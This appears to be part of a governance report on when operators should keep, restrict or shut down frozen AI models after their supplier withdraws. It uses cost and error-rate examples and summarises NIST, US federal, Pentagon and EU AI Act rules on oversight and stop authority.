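When the supplier withdraws, an operator with recent test results has little reason to stop. An operator without them should restrict the uses where a mistake could do serious harm until it has tested the model. The operator can then review its decision regularly, say every three months. It should do so sooner if, for example, someone publishes a new attack that works on the model or an engineer who knows how to reinstall it resigns.

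### What the decision rests on

| | Favours continuing | Favours restricting | Favours shutting down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error on recent cases | Clearly below the limit | Near the limit, or above it for some kinds of case | Above the limit for most cases |
| Known flaws | Contained | Attackers can exploit a function the operator can remove | Attackers can exploit a function the task needs |
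| Fallback | Much worse than the model | Can take over part of the work | Can take over all of it |
| Hardware and staff | Spare machines and several engineers | Enough for part of the work | Nobody could restore the system after a failure |
| Harm from one failure | Small and easy to correct | Serious, but a person can catch the mistake first | Deadly, with no time to catch the mistake |

The rows can support different decisions. A hospital may have a model that makes too many mistakes and no staff free to replace it. It may then have to keep the model for some tasks while it trains people to take over by a set date. Planning a shutdown also gives an operator time to hand over the work in stages, which it would not have if it waited for the last server to fail.

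### Comparing the model with manual work

An imaginary insurer uses a frozen model to settle 1,000 claims a week for minor car damage. The model costs 1 euro a claim. Manual work costs 8 euros, and staff make a mistake in 3 percent of claims. A mistake costs the insurer 200 euros on average, whoever makes it. If the model's error rate is *p*, the model is cheaper while

1 + 200*p* < 8 + 200 × 0.03.

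The right-hand side comes to 14 euros, so the model is worth keeping while its error rate is below 13/200, or 6.5 percent. More generally, the limit is *q* + (*h* − *m*)/*L*, where *q* is the staff's error rate, *h* and *m* are the costs of handling a case by hand and with the model, and *L* is the cost of a mistake.

The insurer's experts check 1,000 fresh claims and find 55 errors. At 5.5 percent, the model costs 12 euros a claim, which is 2 euros less than manual work. But the true rate may be higher than the rate in one sample, so a cautious operator uses the one-sided 95 percent upper limit, which is roughly

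0.055 + 1.645 × √(0.055 × 0.945/1,000) = 0.067.

A true error rate above 6.7 percent would seldom produce a sample this good. Because that is above the break-even rate of 6.5 percent, the insurer can't be confident that the model is still worth using for every claim, so it restricts the model even though the average result still supports keeping it. The insurer would lose only 40 cents a claim at 6.7 percent, and a firm more willing to take risks might carry on. But caution makes more sense with a frozen model, because its error rate is more likely to rise than fall before the next review.

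The insurer could also check another 1,000 claims. If the error rate stayed at 5.5 percent, the upper limit would fall to about 6.3 percent and the model would pass.

To decide which claims the model should stop handling, the insurer divides the sample into routine claims and unusual ones, such as those involving three or more cars.

| Claims | Number | Model errors | Staff error rate | Cost per claim with the model | Cost per claim by hand |
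|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 800 | 28 (3.5%) | 2.25% | €8.00 | €12.50 |
| Unusual | 200 | 27 (13.5%) | 6% | €28.00 | €20.00 |
| All | 1,000 | 55 (5.5%) | 3% | €12.00 | €14.00 |

If the model handles the routine claims and staff handle the rest, the average cost per claim falls to 10.40 euros, lower than if either handled every claim. The insurer's staff can settle 300 claims a week, so they can take over the 200 unusual ones immediately. A complete shutdown would leave 700 claims unsettled every week until the insurer hired more people.

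### When one error can kill

Average cost is the wrong test for a model that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Suppose a hospital counted each death as a loss of 3 million euros and the model saved 7 euros of labour per scan. By that test, the hospital would keep using the model even if it caused one extra death for about every 430,000 scans. Unlike the insurer, which can correct a bad settlement later, the hospital can't use its savings to make up for a death. The same mistake can also affect many patients, because every copy of the model has the same weights and will tend to miss the same kind of bleed.

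For such uses, the operator should set a maximum rate of deadly errors before it tests the model, no higher than the rate that trained staff achieve on the same cases. The model keeps its role only if the upper limit of its measured rate is below this maximum, however much money it saves. If there is too little evidence to tell, it loses that role.

Random samples contain few deadly errors, so the hospital should test the model on dangerous cases. If 1 scan in 100 shows a bleed, 30,000 random scans would contain about 300 bleeds. The hospital can learn roughly as much from 300 recent scans in which doctors confirmed a bleed. If the model finds all 300, it probably misses fewer than 1 percent of similar bleeds. This test leaves out any bleeds that the doctors never found.

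An operator with too few cases can still use the model in a role where one wrong answer can't cause a death by itself. For example, a radiologist could read every scan before seeing the model's answer. If the radiologist misses 1 bleed in 50 and the model misses 1 in 20, 1 in 1,000 bleeds will get past both, provided their mistakes are unrelated. More will get past both if the same faint bleeds are hard for each to detect.

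An army that is unsure of a target can often hold fire, whereas a patient left untreated may die. Holding fire can endanger the army's own troops, but it gives commanders a fallback that needs no second model. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets a similar rule for weapons that can select and attack targets. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must break off the attack or get further input from its operator.

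### Whether a degraded system is better than none

Operators who want to keep a failing model often argue that a degraded system is better than none. Iran kept F-14s flying after their radars failed, and a pilot without radar could still fire a heat-seeking missile at an aircraft he could see. The opposing argument is that false confidence does more harm than having no system. The pilot knew his radar was broken, but a model's answers can look just as convincing after its accuracy has fallen.

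A degraded model can be better or worse than no model, depending on how people use it. Suppose doctors who read 1,000 scans by themselves get 80 wrong, while the model gets 150 wrong. Doctors who simply accept the model's answers will also get 150 wrong. If they read each scan first and look again whenever the model disagrees, they might get only 60 wrong.

The case for keeping a degraded model is strong if its users know its current error rate and can form their own judgement, or if they would otherwise have to guess. A remote clinic without a radiologist might reasonably keep a degraded imaging model, as long as nurses send doubtful cases to a hospital. The case is weak if the model replaces people who would do better. Before accepting that there is no alternative, a reviewer should check whether one exists that is merely slow or expensive.

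### How the decision goes wrong

The comparison with manual work can go wrong because staff lose skills they don't practise. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported signs of this at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help with colonoscopies. Before the centres introduced it, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of the examinations done without AI. The researchers compared ordinary patient records from before and after the change, so other differences may explain part of the fall.

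A failing model also looks better when staff lose their skills. If the insurer's staff began making mistakes in 6 percent of claims instead of 3, the model's limit would rise from 6.5 to 9.5 percent. The model might then pass its review only because the staff had got worse. Even if the model were the cheaper choice that week, the insurer should retrain its staff. It could keep them in practice by having them settle 50 randomly chosen claims a week by hand, which would cost about 100 euros a week at an extra 2 euros per claim.

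People who depend on a model are poor judges of it. A department whose targets depend on the model's speed will miss them if the model stops, and the manager who chose it may not want to admit that it is failing. *Govern*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes organisations whose testers work independently of the developers and report to risk managers or executives. It suggests that this arrangement may counter groupthink and the sunk-cost fallacy, which is the tendency to continue with something because of what has already been spent on it. An operator can apply the same idea by having people outside the department choose the test cases and decide what counts as an error.

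In wartime, an army may lower its standards without noticing. Suppose it approves an image-recognition model at 95 percent accuracy. During an offensive, a commander accepts 92 percent, and the next reviewer compares a result of 89 percent with 92 instead of 95. After two more reviews like this, the army is using a model at 83 percent accuracy, although nobody approved a drop of more than three points at once. The Afghan air force faced similar pressure when it flew its aircraft far beyond their maintenance intervals.

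Reviewers can prevent this by always comparing the model with the original limit. A commander may have good reasons to accept more risk in an emergency, but should then sign for the actual error rate and set a date when the permission ends. In a fast-moving war, that date should be weeks away at most, because an enemy can change its camouflage overnight.

### What official guidance says about retirement

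NIST's AI Risk Management Framework comes with a playbook of voluntary, suggested actions. NIST is revising the framework and will then update the playbook. In the current version, *Manage* lists reasons an organisation may need to bypass or deactivate an AI system, including risks above the organisation's tolerance and fixes beyond its capacity. When a supplier withdraws, an operator can lose the capacity to make many fixes within a day.

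The playbook also suggests decommissioning and preserving components that nobody can update well enough to redeploy. An operator that followed this strictly would permanently retire a frozen model with a serious fault in its weights, unless it could remove the fault by fine-tuning.

An operator can retire a model without deleting it. NIST warns that indiscriminate deletion can increase risk, partly because investigators may later need the system. NIST recommends checking which other systems depend on the model and deciding how long to store it. The imaginary labour ministry didn't discover one of these dependencies until its rehearsal.

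In April 2025, OMB, the White House budget office, issued binding rules for US federal agencies' use of AI outside national-security systems. The rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, even if a person oversees those decisions. Medical diagnosis and decisions about benefits are among the uses presumed to be high-impact. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices and must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that doesn't comply.

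These practices include monitoring for changes in how the agency uses the AI and, where practicable, having a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review its impact assessment, and the person who accepts the risk must sign for it. An agency that can't inspect a model may test it by sending it questions and checking the answers, so compliance is still possible without access to the supplier.

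Only an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, and the officer must recertify each waiver every year. One permitted reason is that compliance would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency that has neglected its fallback could argue this more easily than one that has maintained it. Outsiders also have to rely heavily on agencies' own reports. FedScoop quotes a Labor Department spokesperson saying the department had no active high-risk uses that broke the rules.

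The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter the AI they depend on in national-security systems. It sets no error rate at which the military should shut a system down. It also calls for controllable AI, which it defines by the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but an operator whose supplier has withdrawn may have few ways to correct its model.

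*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, criticises the memorandum for replacing an earlier policy without an equivalent to that policy's minimum risk practices. The memorandum did, however, order a new governance policy within 90 days, which should match the civilian rules as far as appropriate.

The 2023 weapons directive comes closer to a rule for ageing systems. It requires the Pentagon to monitor whether changes in a weapon's design or surroundings call for more testing. Senior officials must also reapprove a modified autonomous weapon if its algorithms, its targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures have changed substantially. If an enemy adapts to a weapon that nobody has modified, that should lead to more testing, but the directive doesn't clearly require senior officials to reapprove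 the weapon.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover software that only recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that treating the whole process of finding and striking a target as a weapon system would require a new definition. The June memorandum ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed annually after that. A week later, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending.

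The European Union's AI Act puts duties on deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI, for example in medicine or public benefits. If a deployer has reason to believe that using a system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system. It must also tell the supplier or distributor and the market surveillance authority. After a serious incident, a deployer that can't reach the supplier must report to the authorities in the supplier's place, within ten days if someone has died.

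Under the EU AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's legal obligations, so repairing a system can add further duties. Most high-risk rules were originally scheduled for August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of them until as late as December 2027, so operators need to check which date applies to their system. The Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national-security purposes.

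### Who can stop the system

NIST's playbook suggests asking whether the person who handles concerns about an AI system has the authority to "modify, limit, or stop" its use. After the supplier withdraws, there may be no outside party watching for faults or able to order a recall, so the operator needs someone with this authority on every shift.

The people using a model should be able to stop it without asking permission. The American weapons directive requires clear procedures for trained operators to deactivate a system's functions. The EU's AI Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It also requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or a similar way to halt them safely.

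Restarting the model should be harder than stopping it. Before a restart, a senior person outside the department that uses the model should review what went wrong and the results of new tests, then sign to accept the remaining risk. Employees need to know that nobody will punish them for a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary. If a contractor runs the machines, its contract must require it to obey a stop order immediately.

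Stopping the model must also start the fallback. If a model directs ambulances, switching it off before a dispatcher is ready could leave emergency calls unanswered. An ambulance service can test this by having the night shift stop the model during a rehearsal, with extra dispatchers standing by. If the shift leader has to telephone a director for permission, the service should give the shift leader the authority to stop the model.
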